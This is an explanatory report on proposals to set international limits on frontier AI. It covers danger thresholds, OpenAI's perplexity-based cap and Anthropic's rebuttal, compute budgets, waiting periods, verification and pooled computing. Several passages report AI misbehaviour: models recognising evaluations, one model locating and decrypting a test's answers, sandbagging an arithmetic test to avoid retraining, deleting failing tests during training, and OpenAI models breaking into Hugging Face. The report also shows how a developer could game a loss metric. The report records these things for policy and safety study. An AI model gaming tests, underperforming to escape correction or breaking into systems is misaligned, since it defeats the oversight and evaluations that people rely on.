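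Anthropic went through most of these steps in 2025 and described the results in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model. It asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached its threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. An international rule would have to specify whether such uncertainty is enough to require safeguards.

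### Four versions of a threshold

Organisations in different countries have put similar thresholds into writing. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory's latest tests. G42 published a framework after the Seoul summit. In the European Union, companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

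| Framework | Threshold for biological harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | "High": meaningful help for people with basic training to create a known threat. "Critical": help for an expert to create a highly dangerous new one, or a model that can do all the work itself | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
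| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | A yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk, based on where people use the model, who might misuse it and what it enables | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspend development, deployment or both |
| G42, 2025 | Abilities that could facilitate a biological threat | Safeguards in rising levels; pause development if the required security is out of reach |
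| EU code of practice, 2025 | Measurable levels of risk, which each company defines for itself | Proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable |

None of these thresholds contains a number that another laboratory could apply directly. Each organisation must decide for itself what counts as meaningful help or as facilitating a threat. Even under the European code, which a regulator backs, the company writes the first version of the threshold.

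Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps people beyond the tools available in 2021. If it used today's internet, which includes free AI models, each new model would add only a little, and a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level without any of them crossing the threshold. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That is understandable for a company with competitors, and it is a good argument for a threshold that binds all competing companies.

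CeSIA and its partners want governments to build that common threshold from the companies' own ones and have someone independent verify it.

### Do American and Chinese institutions agree?

Some observers think much of the agreement already exists. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion essay on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) website, names four dangers that recur in official documents from Washington to Beijing: attacks on computer systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that escape control. The essay introduces these as risks that nobody disputes but later calls loss of control the most debated.

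The four frameworks in the table support only part of this. All of them cover biological weapons and hacking, and G42's covers nothing else. The other three also cover loss of control, but they divide it up differently. OpenAI tracks a model's ability to improve AI systems, while the Shanghai laboratory has also looked separately at deception, self-copying and collusion between models. The frameworks disagree about manipulation. The European code and the Shanghai framework include it, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework in April 2025.

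Researchers from the two countries do work together. The steering committee of a 2026 report on priorities for safety research included Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two professors from Tsinghua University, alongside Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley (Casper and Mindermann, *Singapore Consensus 2026*). But they all took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit any government.

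There is better evidence of what Chinese officials think. In 2025, organisations under China's internet regulator published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding but may foreshadow technical standards (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A third version followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

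The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May 2026 that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. But after the presidents met that month, The Next Web reported that they had no agreement on record about what their AI "guardrails" would cover. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith and argues for tighter export controls alongside narrow talks (McGuire, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*).

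A shared fear is useful because it gives negotiators a subject to discuss, but each side still needs a reason to believe the other's test results. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union both understood what an atomic bomb could do, and they still could not agree on who should disarm first.

### What the tests can show

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most realistic tests so far, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and had them attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the AI models of the time. Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, as did four of the 77 with it (5.2 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

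This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they did not help. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, a gap that just missed the usual standard of significance. So few people finished the core set of tasks that the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from the models lowering the completion rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six, which would nearly double it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling.

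A written test from the same period, the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), produced more worrying results. Its questions are about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. A regulator might have declared the line crossed in 2025 using this test, but would not have done so using the laboratory trial. Answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying one out, so the trial is probably the better guide to what novices could do. But the trial took months, and developers had released stronger models by the time its results came out in February 2026.

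The trial therefore can't settle the matter for later models, which are more capable and which people have had more practice using. Concordia AI, which monitors the risks of leading models, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist has the manual skills they lacked, so might benefit from advice that was useless to them.

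A test can prove that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A model may score poorly only because the testers prompted it badly. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals, by deliberately searching for them, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a model will withstand a determined attacker. The essay on the OECD's site concludes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. It proposes requiring that proof anyway, as regulators do for nuclear power stations, and keeping models off the market if their developers cannot provide it.

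Tests also become less reliable if the model can recognise them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had said so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work. A month later Anthropic described two questions in a web-search test on which the same model had guessed that it was being tested, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answers.

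Recognising a test matters if a model then behaves differently. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test after showing them a document which stated that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 per cent to 34 per cent. The researchers designed the situation to provoke this, so the result doesn't show how often a model would do the same in a real safety test. But an agreement that halts any model scoring above a set mark would create the same incentive to underperform.

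### Too vague, or too late?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which was something like a real test of the IDAIS red line on cyberattacks. Whether they crossed it depends on what counts as serious financial losses "or equivalent harm", which the scientists never defined. Even a clear answer would have had no consequences, because no government had adopted the red line. The incident is a strong example for critics who call red lines too vague and too late.

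Some of the lateness is hard to avoid, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. The Shanghai framework's yellow lines are a sensible answer, since they require precautions before a model reaches the dangerous level. But they work only if models approach that level gradually, and a new model might jump from below the yellow line to above the red one.

Supporters reply that governments rarely begin with a complete system of control. The GCSP essay points to civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states started with narrow, practical measures and built on them. The Global Call cites a longer list of treaties and declarations, but some of its precedents are weak. The 2005 UN declaration on human cloning is not binding, and states adopted it by 84 votes to 34 with many abstentions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaty against landmines,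 and an AI treaty without them would not cover most of the developers it was meant for.

Poison gas is a better precedent, though the limits on it came slowly. The 1925 protocol prohibited only the use of gas in war, and a ban on owning it, with inspectors, took effect 72 years later. A more encouraging precedent is the 1995 agreement to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, which states reached before any army had used them widely. The United States and China both joined. The ban left every other use of lasers alone, including range-finding and surgery, so it is close to what supporters of AI red lines want. It is also a counterexample to Dasdan's point that states accept limits only after seeing the harm.

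However, blinding lasers had little military value, which probably made the ban possible. By the same reasoning, AI that helps novices make biological weapons is the most promising subject for a first agreement, because hardly any government gains from it. Limits on AI hacking would be much harder to agree on, even though all four frameworks cover it, because many governments want that ability for their intelligence services.

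## OpenAI's proposed limit on model capability and Anthropic's reply

A test for a particular danger can find only what the testers thought to look for. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more general limit, based on how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he asked developers to adopt this as a common measure and agree on scores that none of them would pass until they could monitor their models better. He also published OpenAI's scores, accepting that they would show competitors where the company stood.

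Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on model capability and a milestone developers must reach before exceeding it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limit would depend on "perplexity and other measurements". Once developers reached the milestone, they would agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of automatically searching for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking models to become less reliable as models improve.

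Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. The milestone for resuming is almost as vague. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. Finke had the same difficulty when grading conditions for raising a treaty's cap.

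### What the score measures

Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss. For a passage of N tokens,

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. Perplexity itself is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as somebody guessing between two equally likely tokens. Developers take the measurement on a base model, which has finished pretraining but not started reinforcement learning, using text that it did not see in training.

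OpenAI used some of its own source code as the test. The scores below come from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The third column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
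|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities |

These small differences add up over a long text. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space by using fewer bits for likely tokens. A model at 0.76 could compress the same code into about 23 per cent less space than a model at 0.99, if both split it into the same tokens.

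Pachocki prefers log-perplexity to ordinary tests because it has stayed informative for years, while models soon get nearly everything right on the tests. His main example is mathematics. KIberblick reports that soon after OpenAI switched to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that monitoring would improve as fast.

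Loss also has a clear advantage over the compute thresholds in law. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good base model with a tenth of the operations, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but its loss stays the same. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, criticises the proposal but calls loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

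However, loss is a poor guide to which abilities will appear. Pachocki says that he does not know what abilities to expect between 0.68 and 0.70 and that developers may not be testing for them today. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale. This unpredictability makes any particular number hard to justify, but it is also the best reason to have a general limit as well as tests for known dangers.

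No one knows how low the score can go either, since some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same drop would remove about a sixth. So equal drops in the score may not be equally important, and those near the minimum could matter most.

### How soon a limit would apply

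*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A developer at 0.76 would need nearly three years to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

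In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and suggests that the change came when it solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the recent rate partly reflects catching up and may not last. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. It doubts this, but notes OpenAI's admission that its test set is small.

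Negotiators would have trouble setting a limit under this much uncertainty. A first limit of 0.70 might restrict nobody for years, or it might restrict the leading developer before governments had agreed on how to check compliance.

### Why laboratories' scores differ

Each developer uses its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers the scores of Anthropic's models.

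Suppose two models read the same passage and each makes a total error of 1,000 units. If the first model's tokeniser splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the model's error per token is 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1.0. If the second model's tokeniser splits it into 1,300 tokens, the error per token is 1,000 ÷ 1,300 = 0.77. The second model would reach a shared limit much sooner, even though both models predicted the passage equally well.

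Correcting for the length of the text solves this problem. If the passage has 4,000 characters, both models make an error of 0.25 units per character, however their tokenisers split it. OpenAI staff quickly replied to Davidmanheim that this adjustment is easy, and they are right. The same correction may matter for OpenAI's own curve. GPT-4o used a newer tokeniser than GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI did not adjust for the change. The newer tokeniser generally produces fewer tokens, which, without an adjustment, would raise the later scores and hide some of the progress.

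The correction does not help if the laboratories use different test data. OpenAI measures its models on its own private code, and Anthropic also uses its own test. Some text is easier to predict, so the same model might score 0.1 units per character on a settings file full of repeated phrases and 0.3 on a dense piece of scientific code. A company's models may also have an advantage on its own code if they trained on other code by the same engineers. Without a shared test, outsiders can compare how steeply two companies' curves fall but cannot tell which company is ahead.

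A shared test seems feasible. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured open-weight models on three collections of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all newer than any model's training data. He found a strong correlation between scores on the three collections, though scores on individual datasets sometimes correlated less strongly. The strong correlation also partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's recent models score well because they trained on more code.

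Whoever runs a shared test would have to keep replacing the text, because old passages can leak into training data and make a model look better than it is. But new passages increasingly contain writing by AI models, which is probably easier for other models to predict.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered Pachocki twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He wants them to help prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but he gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

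The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's capability index, a combined score for finished models. The table uses the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
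| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also thinks that loss is too easy to manipulate. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a cap they would want a higher one, and they could raise it without weakening the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his view that a company would give up almost nothing by doing this.

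Suppose a model scores 0.76, so its errors on 1,000 tokens add up to 760. One of those tokens is an unimportant symbol that appears only once, and the developer trains the model to give it a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The error on that token becomes 100, which raises the total to nearly 860 and the score to about 0.86. The model can still do everything it could before except write that symbol. In Ivanov's extreme case, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could have any level of capability.

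An inspector who could see the error on every token would catch that trick immediately, but subtler ones would be harder to catch. For instance, a developer might leave some of its best text out of pretraining and add it at a later stage, after the official measurement. Davidmanheim thinks that pretraining loss is still harder to game than most plausible measures, unless a developer sabotages it deliberately. Kaplan thinks that broad capability scores are harder to game than pretraining loss. Deliberate sabotage is the main worry in an agreement between rivals, so Kaplan's view is more convincing.

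Kaplan's last reason is that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. If a faulty checker accepts a program because the model deleted the tests the program failed, training makes that kind of cheating more likely. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan treats his evidence on this as only suggestive.

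He would therefore also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on such measures with OpenAI and others.

The two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" from the start, and he admits in his essay that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves models without lowering their perplexity. They disagree about how much a limit should depend on loss, and neither has proposed a number for any measure.

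### How much progress a cap would stop

Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for tokenisers. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. So about 52 per cent of the progress (range 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued at a fixed loss.

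If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve their base models would put more people and chips into everything else. But reinforcement learning might yield less without better base models, and nobody has tried it for long enough to know.

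OpenAI's own history suggests that a cap on loss alone could miss large gains in capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. Yet Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap on loss alone would therefore have allowed nearly all of that acceleration at OpenAI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already criticised frontier AI laws for being based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the path to more capable models.

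Anthropic also objects that a cap on models would let companies keep learning how to train better ones, a point Lorica (2026) highlights in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Stein-Perlman makes the same objection to any limit on finished models, because methods would accumulate while the limit held and progress could be sudden when it ended. He adds that the limit might end sooner if a rival stole those methods. The draft treaty on superintelligence tries to prevent this accumulation with its ban on research, but neither company has proposed anything similar.

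### Compute budgets

Stein-Perlman would rather limit research than models, preferably through a compute budget that caps how much computing power each company can use to make AI more capable. California's SB 27 includes a limit of this kind. The main difficulty is deciding which work counts toward the cap.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition and three tests for it:

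- cutting the compute that it covers should slow progress substantially;
- this should remain true when companies relabel their work to avoid the limit;
- reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one, so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and for serving outside customers. In doubtful cases they would count the work, since wrongly restricting harmless research does less damage than failing to count research that speeds up AI. If the boundaries proved too hard to judge, they would drop some of the exemptions, including the one for narrow safety work.

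This is sensible, but companies would still push hard against the boundary. A company could train a model to find errors in other models' programs and call it a monitoring tool, even though the same skill makes the model a better programmer.

Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. The earlier study of innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 gives some reason to doubt that, because many of those innovations needed only a few chips. A compute budget would restrict research more tightly if AI agents did most of it, since the agents need a lot of compute to run.

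### Waiting periods and delays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed that after training a much stronger model, a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

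A waiting period is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps to make a better one. It is easier to define than a loss cap, because it needs a test score only to establish which models are strong enough to be covered. It would also give safety researchers time with a new model before its developer relied on it.

But the gain in time may be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued during each wait with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to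 pace the frontier*, is similarly pessimistic but doesn't use a forecasting model. He assumes six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself, so six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

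According to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors are not waiting, so one company probably can't slow the field much by itself. The delay may still be worthwhile for the reason Amodei gave, that it improves the delayed model's security and alignment.

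Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they conclude that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei hardly mentions such an agreement, and he considers a halt infeasible and undesirable.

### Could governments use a measure designed by companies?

A measure that industry helped to design can still be useful to governments. American chemical manufacturers helped to design the inspections of their plants, and those inspections have worked reasonably well at declared sites. American officials also relied on the computer industry's account of which machines would soon be on sale, but this worked less well. Someone outside the companies has to check what they report, even though the companies know the technology best.

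At present, each company measures its own models on data that outsiders cannot see. To check a score, an inspector would need the base model, a test that the developer could not have trained on, and some assurance that the developer will build its product from that same model. Otherwise, the developer could present an old or deliberately weakened model. Base models are intermediate products that companies often keep to themselves, so the inspector would need access inside the laboratory.

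The measurement itself would expose fairly little, because text goes in and one number comes out, much as a chemical inspector's instrument can show only whether a listed substance is present. This is an advantage over tests that require inspectors to explore what a model can do. But checking for manipulation would expose much more, because inspectors would want the error on each token and probably records of what the developer trained on and when. As Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts, greater certainty about cheating requires exposing more secrets.

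Even a single capability score is sensitive. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's scores because competitors would learn from them, and a government would have stronger reasons to conceal how far a military model had advanced. Under an agreement, the two sides might have to give their scores only to a body that both trusted to keep them secret.

Negotiators could also disagree about which text to use in the test. A model trained mainly on Chinese would usually do worse on an English test than an equally capable model trained mainly on English, so its developer could build a more capable model before reaching the limit. A test in several languages would reduce the problem, but negotiators would have to agree on how much of each language to include.

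Anthropic has started to accept some outside checking. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside it, with access like that of its own risk assessment teams. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants legislation to include evaluators with employee-like access.

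Such evaluators could make a loss limit credible within the United States. They would do much less to reassure China unless some of them were Chinese or worked for an international body, and Washington seems very unlikely to allow that inside its leading AI companies. China would presumably be just as unwilling to allow American evaluators inside DeepSeek.

A loss limit would also apply only to models that inspectors know about. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but nobody can measure the loss of the model inside it from outside. Governments would still have to track chips to find undeclared training runs, and could use loss only to judge the runs they found.

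A more modest use, which seems achievable sooner, would be for each developer to keep the same private test for years and report any sharp change in its own curve to a regulator. The regulator would then test the finished models more closely. OpenAI's curve changed sharply in February 2026, and outsiders learnt of it nine months later because the company chose to publish. Reporting of this kind would need no shared test data or agreement on a first limit, but it would still need an outsider who could confirm that the developer had not changed the test.

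## Pooling laboratories, computing power and testing

Most governments could not build a frontier model or even retest one themselves. Many proposals for agreed limits therefore offer some form of sharing, usually called pooling. The term covers three arrangements that differ greatly in cost and in how they would affect safety.

| What states would share | What it could do for safety | How it relates to limits |
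|---|---|---|
| Development of frontier models | Reduce the number of rival projects, which leaves more time for precautions | Members limit themselves by joining, but somebody still has to restrain outsiders |
| Access to computing power | Let more countries adapt and test models; little direct effect on the frontier | A reward for accepting limits, on machines whose operator can enforce them |
| Testing | Produce results that several governments trust | Supplies the measurements that a limit on capability needs |

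### A laboratory with many owners

People who want states to develop frontier models together often call for a "CERN for AI". Twelve European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because the accelerators physicists wanted were becoming too expensive for any one country. Its member states, now about 25, contribute roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs (about $1.5 billion) a year. They pay in proportion to national income, so Germany provides about a fifth, but each has one vote on the governing council.

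*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the leading AI cluster of 2025 at $3 billion. Such costs had been rising 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate the leading cluster of 2028 would cost about $20.6 billion (3 × 1.9³). CERN's members would need nearly fourteen years of contributions to pay for it.

CERN's rules are an even worse fit because its founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that rivals can cooperate on particle physics because it has little military use. He considers a joint American and Chinese AI laboratory neither feasible nor desirable. CERN's recent history supports him, since even with so little military use at stake, it ended its cooperation agreement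 with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

Belfield proposes a partnership led by the United States instead. Abecassis and his co-authors want one made up of "bridge powers", their term for countries with talent and money but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. In the most radical version, proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis in 2023, a Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI.

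| | Exclusive laboratory (Hausenloy and colleagues) | US-led partnership (Belfield) | Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States that sign a ban on other advanced development | The United States; allies in Europe and East Asia, Canada and Australia; leading AI and chip companies | Middle-sized economies, without the United States or China |
| Funding | Member states | Governments and private investors, starting with a pilot project | Money, chips, data or staff, in agreed proportions |
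| Control | Members collectively | The US government, after consulting the others | Members supervise; appointed managers run the project |
| Who gets the models | Signatories share the benefits | The United States first, then members, by remote access or licensed copies | Members decide; probably licences |
| Outsiders | Signatories ban rival projects and allow narrow AI | China stays out and cannot buy the best chips | Some may join as research partners; rivals carry on |

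The exclusive laboratory is the only one of these that is itself a limit. Any large training run elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose, much as a private uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan for atomic energy. But Hausenloy and colleagues did not address the difficult parts, which are whether states would agree to the ban and how anyone would enforce it.

Belfield's proposal comes close to exclusivity without a ban. If the pilot project went well, chip companies would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Once the partnership had trained a model on them, it could pass the chips on to licensed users in member countries and buy the next generation. Private developers could join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models.

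His preferred comparison is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid different amounts for different levels of access. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. He gives its initial research and development cost as $400 billion, but that figure is closer to the cost of developing the aircraft and buying the whole American fleet. Under his proposal, allies would have no vote. They could complain or withdraw, but the clusters would be in the United States under American guard, so an ally that withdrew would leave its investment behind.

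Much of Belfield's case depends on the high cost of frontier training runs. He assumed that these runs would keep growing, possibly to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would require hundreds of billions of dollars. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if that assumption failed. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations is a reason to doubt that assumption. Smaller runs would make a joint project more affordable but also less necessary. They would also weaken the partnership's power over outsiders, because a rival would need fewer chips to keep up.

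A lack of know-how may now hold the bridge powers back more than a lack of hardware. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Their count includes anyone born in Toronto or Paris who has spent a career in California, so it shows how many researchers the bridge powers could try to bring home rather than how many already work there.

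### Shared supercomputers and regional pools

Sharing computing power is much easier, and Europe already does it. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body of the European Union and more than thirty participating states, buys supercomputers and allocates time on them to researchers and companies. Its largest is JUPITER, in Germany, with about 24,000 AI chips. The EU also plans five "AI gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each, which Abecassis and colleagues expected by 2027.

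| Computing power | AI chips |
|---|---|
| JUPITER | about 24,000 |
| Known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States, October 2025 | equivalent to 79,000 H100s |
| One planned EU gigafactory | more than 100,000 |
| Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that belonged to Elon Musk's xAI, 2025 | about 200,000 |
| One-gigawatt data centre, by Belfield's estimate | equivalent to 1,000,000 H100s |
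| Known clusters in the United States, October 2025 | equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s |

The country totals come from Epoch AI's list of known clusters, which leaves out most of the world's chips, so the proportions are more reliable than the absolute numbers. Even so, in 2025 one private site in Memphis had more AI chips than all the known clusters of six large economies combined. Together, the five gigafactories would hold about half as many chips as one of the one-gigawatt sites American companies are building, though newer chips would narrow the gap.

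JUPITER is more powerful than this suggests. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate for a busy H100, the whole machine does 9.6 × 10¹⁸. At that rate, it could match DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in four days and reach 10²⁶ operations in four months. A public machine could therefore train a model on the scale of many of Anthropic's recent ones, if its other users agreed to wait and its staff knew how. But developers also need a lot of computing power for experiments before the final run, and JUPITER has thousands of other calculations to do. It could also exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in 29 hours, so inspectors would have to watch shared machines as closely as private ones.

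Most countries have nothing comparable. On 23 November 2026 the United Nations and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, partly about that gap. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that many countries lack the means to test models made elsewhere or to deal with cyberattacks, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

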